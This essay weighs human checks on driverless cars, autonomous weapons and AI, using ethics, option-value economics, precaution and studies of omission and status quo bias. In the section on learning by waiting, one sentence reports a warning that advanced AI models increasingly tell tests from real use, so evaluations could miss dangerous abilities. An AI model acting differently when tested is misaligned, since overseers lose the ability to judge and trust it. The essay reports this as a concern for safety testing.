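In *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues that an official who blocks a drug does more than let a patient die, so she need not deny that killing is worse than letting die. She holds that patients have rights of self-medication, which she explains in Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017) include the right to buy and use unapproved treatments. On this view, an official who keeps a treatment from a dying patient is responsible for the death, much as someone who prevents a rescue is responsible when the victim dies.

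Hosein discusses a similar argument about self-defense. A man is about to defend himself with a cricket bat against an attacker, but somebody ties his hands and the attacker breaks his legs. The person who tied his hands shares responsibility for the injury. Governments similarly limit the force people may use to protect themselves, so perhaps a government is as responsible for the resulting harm as if it had caused it directly.

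Hosein answers first with a case in which Foot's driver had earlier given a villain the harpoon that sank the five people's raft. The driver would share the blame for their danger and have an especially strong duty to save them, but it would still be wrong to run over an innocent person to do so. Hosein also answers that people have no complaint against fair limits on self-defense, because the limits make each of them safer overall.

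That second answer assumes that the requirement makes everyone safer, which may not be true of a human check. If requiring a human driver made each person less safe, officials could not defend the requirement as protecting everyone. They would have to show that it protected some people from a danger that others had no right to impose.

### What the regulator is doing

A rule that requires a human check could be a refusal to help, a barrier to a rescue, or a way to stop one party from endangering another, depending on who wants to use the machine and who would bear the risk.

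A city that could buy a safer ambulance system but doesn't is withholding help. It has failed to save the patients who die, but it has not killed them. Using a rule to stop a driverless car company that is ready to put its cars on the road looks more like blocking a rescue.

But a machine that kills 20 people while saving 60 differs from an ordinary rescuer. If a police officer stopped Foot's driver from running over the person on the road to reach the five, the five would drown, but few people would call the officer their killer. An official does wrong by blocking a rescue only if the rescuer had a right to carry it out. The comparison with a blocked rescue assumes that the company has this right, so it can't establish it.

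A better argument for the company is that a fleet of cars spreads a small risk over many people, most of whom also benefit from the cars, while Foot's driver kills a particular person who gains nothing from the trip. Suppose 10 million people share the danger equally. If 100 of them die each year under human control and 60 die with the machine, the machine lowers each person's annual risk from 1 in 100,000 to 0.6 in 100,000. Even the 20 people the machine kills were safer with it, judged by what anyone could have known beforehand.

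The argument fails if some people bear the risk and others get the benefit. If the 60 people saved are all passengers and the 20 killed are all pedestrians, the company is making pedestrians less safe for the benefit of its customers, which is much closer to running over one person to save five. The totals are the same in both versions, so a regulator needs to know who is likely to die as well as how many.

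It is also unclear whether a regulator that let the machine run would be doing the harm itself. Hosein argues that a government doesn't authorize an action just by failing to prohibit it, so the company, not the regulator, would kill the 20. Issuing a permit is more than failing to prohibit, and Sunstein and Vermeule count it as a government action. But governments also license human drivers, who kill 100 people a year in the example. A regulator choosing between licensing people and licensing machines therefore has much the same relation to the deaths either way. This makes the moral defense of caution weaker for cars than for drugs, because the deaths a drug would prevent are caused by disease, which no government licenses.

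The defense is weaker still for some military decisions. If an army rejects an accurate autonomous weapon and sends soldiers or less accurate weapons instead, they may kill more civilians by mistake. The army would cause the deaths either way, so the distinction between causing a death and failing to prevent one gives no reason to prefer the soldiers. The distinction could still favor human control where the army would leave a target alone if it didn't use the autonomous weapon.

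### Whether consent separates machines from drugs

Flanigan's case depends heavily on the idea that patients who take a new drug accept its risks. In a passage quoted in Cato Unbound's *Tear Up the Permission Slip* (2017), she points out that people may agree to take a dangerous drug but can't agree to a policy that makes them suffer or die while they wait for a helpful one. She would accept a system in which agencies such as the FDA certify drugs without banning uncertified ones, as Jonathan Anomaly explains in a review of *Pharmaceutical Freedom*.

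A certificate would not solve the problem with driverless cars, because a passenger could check it before getting in, but a pedestrian has no say in which cars come down the street. A civilian in a war zone has even less say in which weapons an army uses.

If consent matters, advocates of machines can't simply borrow the strongest argument against drug regulation, because a right to take risks with one's own body doesn't include a right to impose them on other people. The victims of delay also have different complaints. A patient refused a drug can complain that officials overruled a choice about the patient's own body. The complaint on behalf of a pedestrian who dies because driverless cars came late is that officials failed to provide more protection, not that they overruled such a choice. Passengers are closer to patients, since a ban on driverless taxis stops them from accepting a risk,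 although other people would bear it too.

The contrast is incomplete because drugs can endanger people who never took them. The bioethicist Craig Klugman makes this point against Flanigan in Cato Unbound's *Often, Doctor Knows Best* (2017). Overuse of antibiotics, for example, breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Doctors also treat patients without consent in some emergencies. In Cato Unbound's *Don't Let Medical Autonomy Become Abandonment* (2017), Alison Bateman-House, another critic of Flanigan, discusses experimental treatment of patients who cannot yet make decisions. Doctors must ask permission to continue once the patient can decide, but until then the patient's welfare can take priority. A regulator could not ask every pedestrian for consent, but might reason similarly if the cars would make those same pedestrians safer.

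However, consent gives no reason to prefer human drivers, because the people they kill didn't agree to the risk either. If a lack of consent were enough to rule out a danger, it would rule out ordinary cars before safer ones. Voters may have accepted human driving through the laws they support, but they could accept driverless cars in the same way. People are more used to the danger from human drivers, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to it.

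### A soldier's freedom not to shoot

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would keep a human check even if the machines obeyed the law of war better than people do. The law professors Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky (2025) defend this position in *Programmed to Obey* and would require a person who can intervene in the choice of target during an attack. Their main reason is that the law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but never obliges them to.

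Soldiers sometimes use this freedom. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns gives another example in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). In December 1943 a German pilot, Franz Stigler, came across a damaged Allied bomber and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down.

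Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would attack every lawful target, all the time, so armies would use the full force the law allows. They know that soldiers' emotions produce cruelty as well as mercy, so they base their argument on choice instead of compassion. While a person is deciding, the outcome is still open, and someone in the line of fire can hope to live. They think this openness is part of human dignity, for the soldier as well as the target.

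But a soldier who is free to spare a lawful target can also shoot an unlawful one. Suppose that in one campaign human soldiers spared ten enemy fighters whom machines would have killed, but also killed 30 more civilians than machines would have. The freedom that gave the fighters a chance of mercy would also have led to the additional civilian deaths. Basing the argument on the value of human choice instead of compassion doesn't avoid this problem, because those 30 deaths also result from leaving the choice to soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that human control might have to give way if machines performed dramatically better.

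A commander could also exercise restraint in advance by ordering a machine to ignore anyone who was unarmed or running away, even if the law allowed an attack. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that such a machine would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that states plan to build one. They add that its mercy would still follow preset rules, and it's true that nobody would have thought to write one about trousers. We can't tell from a handful of famous stories whether soldiers' unplanned mercy saves more people than a commander's planned restraint could.

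### Dignity against lives saved

Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations from 2010 to 2016, separates whether machines can choose targets properly from whether they should. He then supposes that machines become clearly better at it than people, and asks whether defenders of human rights would give up a technology that saves lives for something as vague as dignity.

Heyns argues that they should, at least where no person has meaningful control. A machine can't understand what a life is worth, and he thinks it treats the person it kills as an object to destroy. The people who program it also decide in advance to kill, without knowing the circumstances. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which prevents the judge from considering the individual. He also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that let the defense minister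 order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court did so partly because this would violate the dignity of the people on board, even if it saved others on the ground.

In Heyns's view, human rights law already accepts some loss of life for the sake of other values. It forbids torture even when it might save lives, and limits mass surveillance even though more spying might prevent attacks. He argues that the right to life protects a life with dignity, not mere survival.

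Heyns does not extend this to driverless cars. They may have to make choices that lead to deaths, but they are designed to avoid harm, unlike weapons, which are designed to kill. He would also accept that a weapon is under human control if people programmed it and had a real chance to override it, even if they did not approve every shot. He might allow one to enter a building and attack a particular commander whom a person had identified, if this spared the civilians inside. He thinks an army might even have a duty to use weapons like these.

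The comparison with torture is weaker than it looks. A ban on torture protects prisoners from it, but under a ban on autonomous weapons a soldier may still lawfully kill enemy fighters, perhaps with artillery aimed at a point on a map, without knowing anything about them as individuals. The weapons ban changes how somebody makes the decision to kill, which is a smaller benefit to weigh against lost lives. The German case also involved innocent passengers, whom the state could not lawfully attack as enemies.

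Civilians have dignity too, and one who dies because a frightened soldier misread a scene has received no more individual consideration than a machine would have given. Heyns replies that the threat affects more people than those who die. Everyone who might one day be a target would have to live without hope of mercy from the other side, and people who leave the killing to machines may try less hard to prevent wars. The worry about future wars is serious, but it is a prediction about lives lost, so it doesn't show that dignity should outweigh lives. The loss of hope might be reason enough to ban the weapons if they saved only a few civilians, but if they saved thousands, it is hard to see how anyone could justify the ban to the families of the dead by saying that enemy soldiers had an interest in being killed by a person.

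## The case for waiting when harm cannot be undone or is poorly understood

An official who counts every death equally and expects a machine to save lives can still be right to delay it when the decision to use it would be hard to reverse and waiting would show whether that decision was a mistake. The argument doesn't depend on any view about dignity or about whether killing is worse than letting die.

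### The option value of waiting

Economists first made the argument for waiting about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

A planner who doesn't know what a forest will be worth might average its possible values and build the road if the road is worth more. Henry proved that planners who reason this way build too often, even if they are neutral about risk. They overlook the choice to leave the forest standing, learn more about its value and then decide. Building the road rules out that choice, because no one can bring the forest back. The option value of waiting is the gain from postponing an irreversible step until people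 know more.

The same reasoning applies to a machine. Suppose deploying it now would save *b* lives this year, but there is a probability *p* that it is harmful in some way nobody has noticed. If it is harmful, the loss is *h* lives if its operators can withdraw it, and a much larger number, *H*, if they can't. Waiting a year would reveal whether it is harmful. If it is safe, *b* people will have died during the delay. If it is harmful, officials will never deploy it and will avoid the loss. Waiting is therefore better only if *p* times the loss is greater than *b*.

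Let *b* be 40, as in the earlier example, and let *p* be 1%.

| | Loss if harmful | Average loss from deploying now | Lives saved this year by deploying now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operators can withdraw it** | 500 | 5 | 40 | Deploy |
| **Operators cannot withdraw it** | 10,000 | 100 | 40 | Wait |

The break-even loss is 4,000 lives. Below that, a 1% chance of harm doesn't justify a year's delay.

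An analyst who compared only deploying now with never deploying would get the second row wrong. Suppose a safe machine would save 40 lives a year for nine more years, or about 356 lives after allowing for the 1% chance of harm. Deploying now adds 40 and subtracts 100, which leaves 296, much better than never deploying. But waiting a year is better still, because it keeps the 356 and avoids the risk.

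### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that the official will learn something by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision maker learns nothing in the meantime. In the second row of the table, suppose a year of testing had only a 30% chance of exposing a harmful machine. Waiting would then avoid 30 deaths on average instead of 100, but lose 40 lives, so deploying would be better. Waiting is better only if the tests have more than a 40% chance of finding the problem. If nobody is running tests, the official gives up 40 lives and faces the same choice a year later.

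The calculation also depends on what "irreversible" means. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forward. This applies to the deaths of the 40 people during the wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes a similar point about climate policy, where both the money spent on cutting emissions and the warming that occurs while governments delay may be irreversible. *H* differs from *h* in whether people can stop the losses once they recognize the mistake. Deaths in car crashes are permanent, but a regulator can prevent more of them by taking a dangerous fleet off the road. When Tabarrok argues that wrong approvals tend to come to light and wrong refusals don't, he assumes that the losses from most wrong approvals can be stopped in this way.

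Option value can also be small. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. An official should therefore try to estimate *b* properly before worrying about refinements such as option value. The theory is also less clear-cut when a decision is a matter of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognized, but not in every case.

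### Whether people learn by waiting or by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the argument to technologies, such as generative AI, that could spread through a whole economy. In the model, the technology raises growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some of the industries using it could not then switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will occur. A planner should therefore admit the technology to the least dangerous industries first and move faster as confidence in its safety grows.

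In their numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Industries using the technology would then suffer damage worth between one and five times their output, and half of them could not switch back. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and their formula implies that no industry should adopt it for roughly the first 18. The wait is this long because learning is slow. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has only fallen to about 8%.

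If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Counterintuitively, a more productive technology should be adopted more slowly in the model, because the damage grows with the technology's power and because, when growth is fast, a short delay sacrifices little compared with the gains to come. The result reverses if the possible damage is small. The model also measures output, and a delay that barely affects output over decades can still be fatal to someone who needs the technology this year.

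Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows that their conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. Gans instead assumes that use reveals harms, and that wider use makes this more likely.

For example, suppose a system has a 55% chance of being safe, in which case it saves 40 lives a year, and a 45% chance of being harmful, in which case it causes 50 deaths a year. On average, it would cause a net loss of half a life a year, so officials who could learn nothing more about it would refuse it. Now suppose that a year of full use would certainly reveal any harm, and a year of use at half scale would have a 50% chance of doing so. Officials use the system fully in the second year unless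 they have found harm.

| First-year choice | Average lives saved over two years |
|---|---|
| Refuse, and learn nothing | 0 |
| Use fully, can withdraw | 21.5 |
| Use fully, cannot withdraw | −1 |
| Use at half scale, cannot withdraw that half | 4.9 |
| Wait, while laboratory tests have a 50% chance of finding harm | 10.75 |

If the official can withdraw the system, it is worth using even though, on average, it would cause slightly more deaths than it prevented in its first year. If the official can't withdraw it, limited use is still better than none. Waiting is better than limited use only because the laboratory in the last row is as likely to find the harm as limited use is, and without the laboratory, waiting would save nobody.

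Long before the current debate about AI, the economists Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accepted in *Quasi-Option Value* that option value gives no general reason to hold back when people can learn only by going ahead. An oil company, for example, has to drill to find out how much oil lies off the California coast. But nobody has to clear a forest to find out whether its plants have medical uses, and Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental risks were like this. They added that people may learn as much from a little development as from a lot, so an oil company can start with a few exploratory wells.

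Driverless cars are more like the oil example. Companies can learn a good deal from simulations and test tracks, but some situations only occur on real streets, and a regulator can withdraw a permit. California's staged permits work like exploratory wells. Autonomous weapons are harder to classify. Exercises can't fully reproduce an enemy who is trying to deceive the weapon, but starting a war to collect better data isn't an option.

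Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs and building materials, but less well when people change their behavior in response to the technology. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still have broad effects once everyone uses it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that advanced AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities before release. If so, researchers may learn much less from a year in the laboratory than the calculation assumes.

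Neither side claims that its assumption always holds. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people about misuse, but note that it might also increase the risk. Before deciding that delay is prudent, an official has to judge whether people would learn more about the particular machine by waiting or by using it.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective measures before anyone has proved a harm. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains a weak version, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This fits the two-period calculation well. A 1% chance of harm is far from proof, but it can justify waiting if the loss is large enough, and someone has to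 count what the protection costs to judge whether it is cost-effective.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle require protection whenever an activity threatens harm, and make the activity's supporters prove that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmental campaigners wrote in 1998, is the usual example.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every choice, including the cautious one. It forbids deploying the machine in the earlier example, which would kill 20 people a year, and it also forbids refusing the machine, which would leave 60 people to die whom it would have saved. A defender can reply that the principle covers only new activities, but that exempts human drivers, who kill 100 people a year, from having to prove anything. The exemption would make sense if the danger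 from human drivers were well understood and the machine might kill far more than 20. The reason for caution would then be the size of the possible loss, and the machine's novelty would matter only as a sign of it.

Sunstein proposes narrower principles. When a harm may be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later, as an investor pays for an option. When a catastrophe is possible, they should give special attention to the worst case, partly because people often underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely event. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, for example, is an expected loss of 100 lives, even though it may feel remote.

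Attention to the worst case can go too far. An official who always avoided the worst possible outcome would refuse the machine whether the chance of losing 10,000 lives was 1% or one in a million. At one in a million, the average loss is a hundredth of a life, and the official would give up 40 lives to avoid it. The rule is more defensible when nobody can estimate the chance even roughly, but officials can often give a range. If they put the chance between 0.1% and 5%, the average loss is between 10 and 500 lives, and much of that range is above 40, which favors waiting.

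A human check may save more lives than a complete delay. Suppose a supervisor slows the machine down so that it saves 30 lives this year instead of 40, but would shut down a harmful machine in time in nine cases out of ten. The average loss falls from 100 lives to 10, so using the machine with the check saves a net 20 lives. Waiting saves none this year, and using the machine alone loses a net 60. But if the supervisor would act in time in only half of cases, the average loss is 50, and waiting is better again. The value of a check therefore depends on how likely the supervisor is to stop the harm in time, and automation bias makes that less likely.

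Critics of precaution sometimes propose an "innovation principle", under which regulators would consider how a rule would affect new technology. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the two principles are compatible in their weak forms, which require regulators to take full account of the consequences of their mistakes. That seems right, but it means regulators can't use either principle to decide a case without numerical estimates of those consequences.

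### Faults that many copies share

A tired driver endangers the people nearby, but a fault in a driverless car may exist in every car that runs the same software, so many cars could fail at once. This kind of correlated failure, which can affect any machine with many copies, is one reason to fear that a machine's worst year could be far worse than its average year.

In December 2023 a Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. A few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup, because the software in both cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo corrected the software across its fleet. Shared software also makes mistakes easier to correct, since human drivers can't all learn from one crash in this way.

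Even a quick correction may come too late. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some businesses took days to recover. If an update had made a million cars brake wrongly at once, withdrawing it an hour later would not have helped anyone already hurt.

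Ordinary safety records are weak evidence about such events. Suppose a fleet has a 10% chance each year of a shared failure that kills 200 people. It has a 59% chance of getting through five years without one, and a 35% chance of getting through ten. If the trigger is something that affects all the cars at once, such as a bad update or a power cut, more cars would add miles to the record without adding much evidence. Waymo's millions of miles are therefore much better evidence about everyday crashes than about rare shared faults.

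This danger lasts as long as the machines share software, so it is a reason for a permanent power to stop the fleet, but not for a permanent driver in every car. A company can limit the damage without drivers by installing an update on a few cars first and watching what happens. Regulators can also encourage variety. Gans recommends public support for several different approaches to AI, because a regulator who discovers a harm needs a safer alternative to switch to. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor and the industry then stuck with it.

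### Conditions nobody has tested

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus rejects several popular objections to autonomous weapons, including the claim that nobody would be responsible for what they do, but finds the weapons problematic at present because they are hard to predict. An autonomous weapon has more freedom than a simple automatic one in how it carries out its orders, and may learn from experience. If an army programs it to destroy enemy tanks, it will look only for tanks, but commanders can't easily tell which tank it will attack, or when or where, so they can't know which civilians will be nearby. Leveringhaus thinks commanders are responsible for that risk because they know before they launch the weapon that it may act in ways they didn't expect.

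If the objection to a weapon is that it is currently unpredictable, that supports a temporary check on its use. Engineers could remove the need for the check in particular conditions by showing that the weapon behaves reliably in them, and armies already vary human control according to conditions. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, describe the British Brimstone missile, which can search a set area for armored vehicles by itself or follow a laser to a target that a person has picked. Operators choose between the two modes partly based on whether civilians or friendly troops are close.

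Driverless cars can also be given more independence in stages, on the roads and in the weather where they have a good record. This is harder in war, because an enemy who learns what a weapon was trained to recognize will disguise tanks as something else, or make something else look like a tank. A new model or a new enemy could make old tests out of date, so officials may have to bring back a human check they had dropped. Leveringhaus also doubts that a machine could ever judge whether a particular person is a fighter or a civilian. If he is right, a human check on attacks against people would have to stay.

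Unfamiliar conditions justify a human check only if a person would handle them better than the machine. Santoro doubts that a soldier with seconds to decide would. A check is easier to justify when the person has time or knows something the machine's sensors can't detect.

### Escalation between armed forces

Some opponents worry more about autonomous weapons starting a war that nobody chose than about a weapon hitting the wrong target. Suppose an autonomous drone misclassifies an enemy maneuver as an attack and fires. The enemy's machines fire back within seconds, and the first side's machines classify the return fire as confirmation of an attack. Every machine except the first may be working as its designers intended, and hundreds of people could be dead before either government knows fighting has started.

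On May 6, 2010, computer trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9%, though they recovered most of the loss within minutes. The exchanges were able to cancel the most extreme trades afterwards, but a war started by mistake is among the clearest examples of a loss that later decisions cannot undo.

The evidence about weapons is thinner. The RAND Corporation, a research organization that works for the US military, reported in 2020 that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in one of its war games. This shows that such escalation is plausible, but players in a game may take risks that real leaders would not. Supporters of human checks also point to September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. The case shows that a human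 check can prevent a disaster, but not that it reliably will, since a less skeptical officer might have passed the warning on.

Waiting for more tests would do little to remove this danger, because an army can study its own machines but can't find out how they will interact with foreign machines whose software is secret. This makes escalation a better reason for a lasting check than unpredictability in general. It supports a check on decisions to begin or widen a fight, when leaders may have time to think. It is a weaker reason to restrict purely defensive systems. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. Its operators can override it in principle, but they have only a split second, so it is already autonomous in practice. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow full autonomy for some defensive weapons that attack objects instead of people.

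One country's restraint may also fail to prevent the war. In the earlier example, waiting leads to 40 deaths but prevents an average of 100. If there is a 70% chance that a rival's weapons would cause the same disaster anyway, waiting prevents only 30 deaths on average and is no longer worth it. Hammes's argument that democracies can't do without autonomous weapons is strongest in this situation. The risk that a rival will use them anyway also explains why opponents usually ask for a treaty that binds every country.

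### Precaution in the campaign against autonomous weapons

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, made the first prominent case for such a treaty. It called for a ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, which some experts then expected within 20 to 30 years. It argued that the weapons would be unable to follow the laws of war, but the reason for acting so early was precautionary. Steve Goose, Human Rights Watch's arms director, warned that countries would be harder to persuade once they had invested in the technology. In the terms of the two-period model, he feared that politics would turn *h* into *H*. An army can switch off a weapon quickly, but it probably won't if its plans depend on the weapon and its rivals have one too.

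Other opponents put the burden of proof on the weapons' supporters. In 2013 more than 270 engineers, computer scientists and other experts signed a statement calling for a ban. They argued that there was no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately enough or judge how much force was proportionate. In a report to the UN that year, Heyns called only for a moratorium until governments had agreed on rules.

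Option value supports a moratorium rather than a permanent ban, since the point of waiting is to decide later with better information. Critics can therefore fairly ask what evidence would end any check that a government defends as temporary, and who is collecting that evidence. A permanent ban needs a further reason. One might be that the danger would remain however well the weapons performed in tests, as with escalation. Another might be that machines should not kill people even if they do it accurately.

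Amoroso and Tamburrini use both reasons. They would ban autonomous weapons that kill people on the basis of duties and rights, whatever the consequences. They would also restrict other autonomous weapons that threaten peace, such as a drone swarm that could destroy a country's infrastructure without directly killing anyone. But they concede that consequences alone can't easily justify banning every lethal autonomous weapon, because some pose no serious threat to overall human welfare. Someone who gives every death equal weight would therefore have to judge the weapons case by case.

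Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, to prohibit those that target people, and to limit where, when and how armies use the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons would stop applying to a weapon once its users could adequately predict its effects, but the ban on weapons that target people would still cover one that never hit a civilian. In 2023 the Committee's president and the UN secretary-general called for a treaty by 2026.

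## Whether preferring a human check is a bias

There can be good reasons for a human check, such as the risk that every machine has the same fault, even if most people who want a check have never thought about those reasons. Critics say people want one mainly because of omission bias and status quo bias. Psychologists have studied both biases for decades, mostly by asking people about vaccines, investments and acts of petty malice, and more recently about driverless cars.

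### The vaccine experiment

In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published what became the standard experiment on omission bias. They asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Each participant named the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their child.

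A parent who only wanted the child to live would accept any rate below 10. Baron and Ritov (1994) report in *Reference points and omission bias* that most people's answers were well below 9. Among those who showed this reluctance, the average answer was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

A participant who answered 5 treated a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from the flu. Someone with that attitude would still accept the machine in the earlier example, which saves three people for each one it kills, but might reject one only somewhat better than people. The participants who would accept no risk from the vaccine would presumably reject both machines.

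Ritov and Baron also told some participants that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. This sharply reduced the reluctance to vaccinate, which suggests that people were bothered less by acting than by killing a child who would otherwise have lived. The machine's 20 victims would otherwise have lived too, and many philosophers think that is a good reason to object. It is a poor reason in the vaccine case, though, because the parent is choosing for one child, and vaccination lowers that child's chance of dying.

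### Blame for acting and for staying silent

Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron (1991) studied blame with a story about a tennis player called John, who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing at dinner before the match. In another, he is about to recommend it when the opponent orders it, and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and the other 23 saw no difference.

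Those participants compared the endings side by side. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) showed each of 313 Americans only one ending. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, and also used a second story from the original experiment, in which a witness to a car accident tries to protect the driver at fault by either lying to the police or saying nothing. Participants again judged the harmful act more immoral than the harmful silence, by a similar amount in both stories.

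Participants also thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more, especially in the story about the witness, so some of the extra blame may reflect a belief about intentions. In both stories the main character means to harm someone or is willing to see an innocent person punished, which isn't true of an official who delays a machine. The experiments are good evidence about how people judge wrongdoers, but only indirect evidence about how they would vote on driverless cars.

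In a 2022 meta-analysis, Siu Kit Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 49 measured effects from 21 samples. The average effect was Hedges' *g* = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group (the standard deviation), with a slight correction for small samples. If scores on a blame scale had a standard deviation of 20 points, a *g* of 0.45 would be a gap of 9 points.

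If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen person judging the act would give a harsher score than a randomly chosen person judging the omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. At the ends of the interval, the figure would be about 54% and 71%. Omission bias is probably real but moderate, and judgments of acts and omissions overlap a great deal. The average effect may be overestimated because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and tests for this problem gave mixed results.

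The effect was larger for blame than for decisions. That fits better with the claim that officials fear blame for approving a bad machine than with the claim that voters would choose a policy that kills more people.

Another experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron also casts doubt on the second claim. In it, a bystander can switch a train heading for workers to another track. Most participants thought it worse to switch the train from two men to three than to let it hit three. But when the choice led to two deaths instead of three, participants split about evenly on whether switching the train or leaving it alone was better, and many rated the two equally. People seem to penalize an act mainly when it makes things worse. If so, they may have little objection to approving a machine once they believe it will save lives.

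### Whether omission bias is general

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, doubted that the vaccine studies had found a general bias. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks from the vaccine and the disease were balanced. Someone with omission bias would be expected to refuse, but a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate.

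Connolly and Reb blamed the earlier results partly on the way researchers had asked the question. People are not used to working out the highest death rate they would accept, and a simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating may better show what they would do. Connolly and Reb also found that people's choices depended on how much regret they expected to feel if things went badly, which led some to refuse the vaccine and others to choose it. Few participants mentioned acting or not acting when they explained their decisions.

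Baron and Ritov replied with *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004), which reported new experiments using what they considered better methods. They again found omission bias. They also found a preference for what is normal, but it was too small to explain the omission bias. They conceded that the bias came largely from people distinguishing between causing harm directly and indirectly, and that some people were biased toward action. But they argued that omission bias would be worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority had it.

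A substantial minority can matter at a public hearing, but it can't explain why a majority would want a human check. The point about directness also complicates the charge, because an official who licenses driverless taxis causes a death only indirectly, since the company's software does the driving. People who mind direct harm most might therefore object more to the company than to the official.

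In their 1994 paper, Baron and Ritov call the preference a bias because it stops people from achieving their goals. By that standard, the preference is a mistake for a parent whose only goal is to keep a child alive, but not necessarily for a voter who objects to killing on principle.

### Attachment to the present arrangement

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a series of choices. In one, some students had to imagine that they had inherited money and choose among four investments. Others had the same four options, but the inheritance was already invested in one of them, and the taxes and fees for switching were insignificant. Across the questions, students chose an option more often when the questionnaire presented it as the existing arrangement.

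To show the size of status quo bias, Samuelson and Zeckhauser imagine an election between two equally popular candidates. If incumbency worked like the status quo in their experiments, the incumbent would win by 59% to 41%, though they don't claim to have explained real elections. In the experiments, the bias was weaker when people had a strong preference and stronger when they had more options. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions and found strong support for the bias in three.

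Inaction usually preserves the status quo, so omission bias is hard to tell apart from status quo bias. In 1992, Ritov and Baron tried to separate them by telling participants that keeping the existing arrangement would require action. Participants preferred to do nothing and let the arrangement change, which suggests that much of what looks like status quo bias is a preference for inaction. Later experiments, including some by Baron and Ritov, still found some attachment to the status quo after separating the two.

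If a city were evenly divided over whether taxis needed human drivers, a bias of this size could produce a comfortable majority for keeping the drivers. But the same bias would favor driverless taxis in a city where they had already run for years. Status quo bias can therefore explain resistance to removing a human check, but not a demand to add one where none has existed.

### Victims with names

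Critics also say that people care more about a victim they can identify than about one they know only as a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) argued in *Sympathy and callousness* that identifiable victims evoke more sympathy and attract more donations, so they tend to receive more than their share of help.

Recent attempts to replicate this research have failed. According to the entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's online record of replications, Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2007 study and found an effect of zero to three decimal places. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a different well-known experiment with 2,003 Americans. The original had found more generosity toward a single identified victim, but the replication did not.

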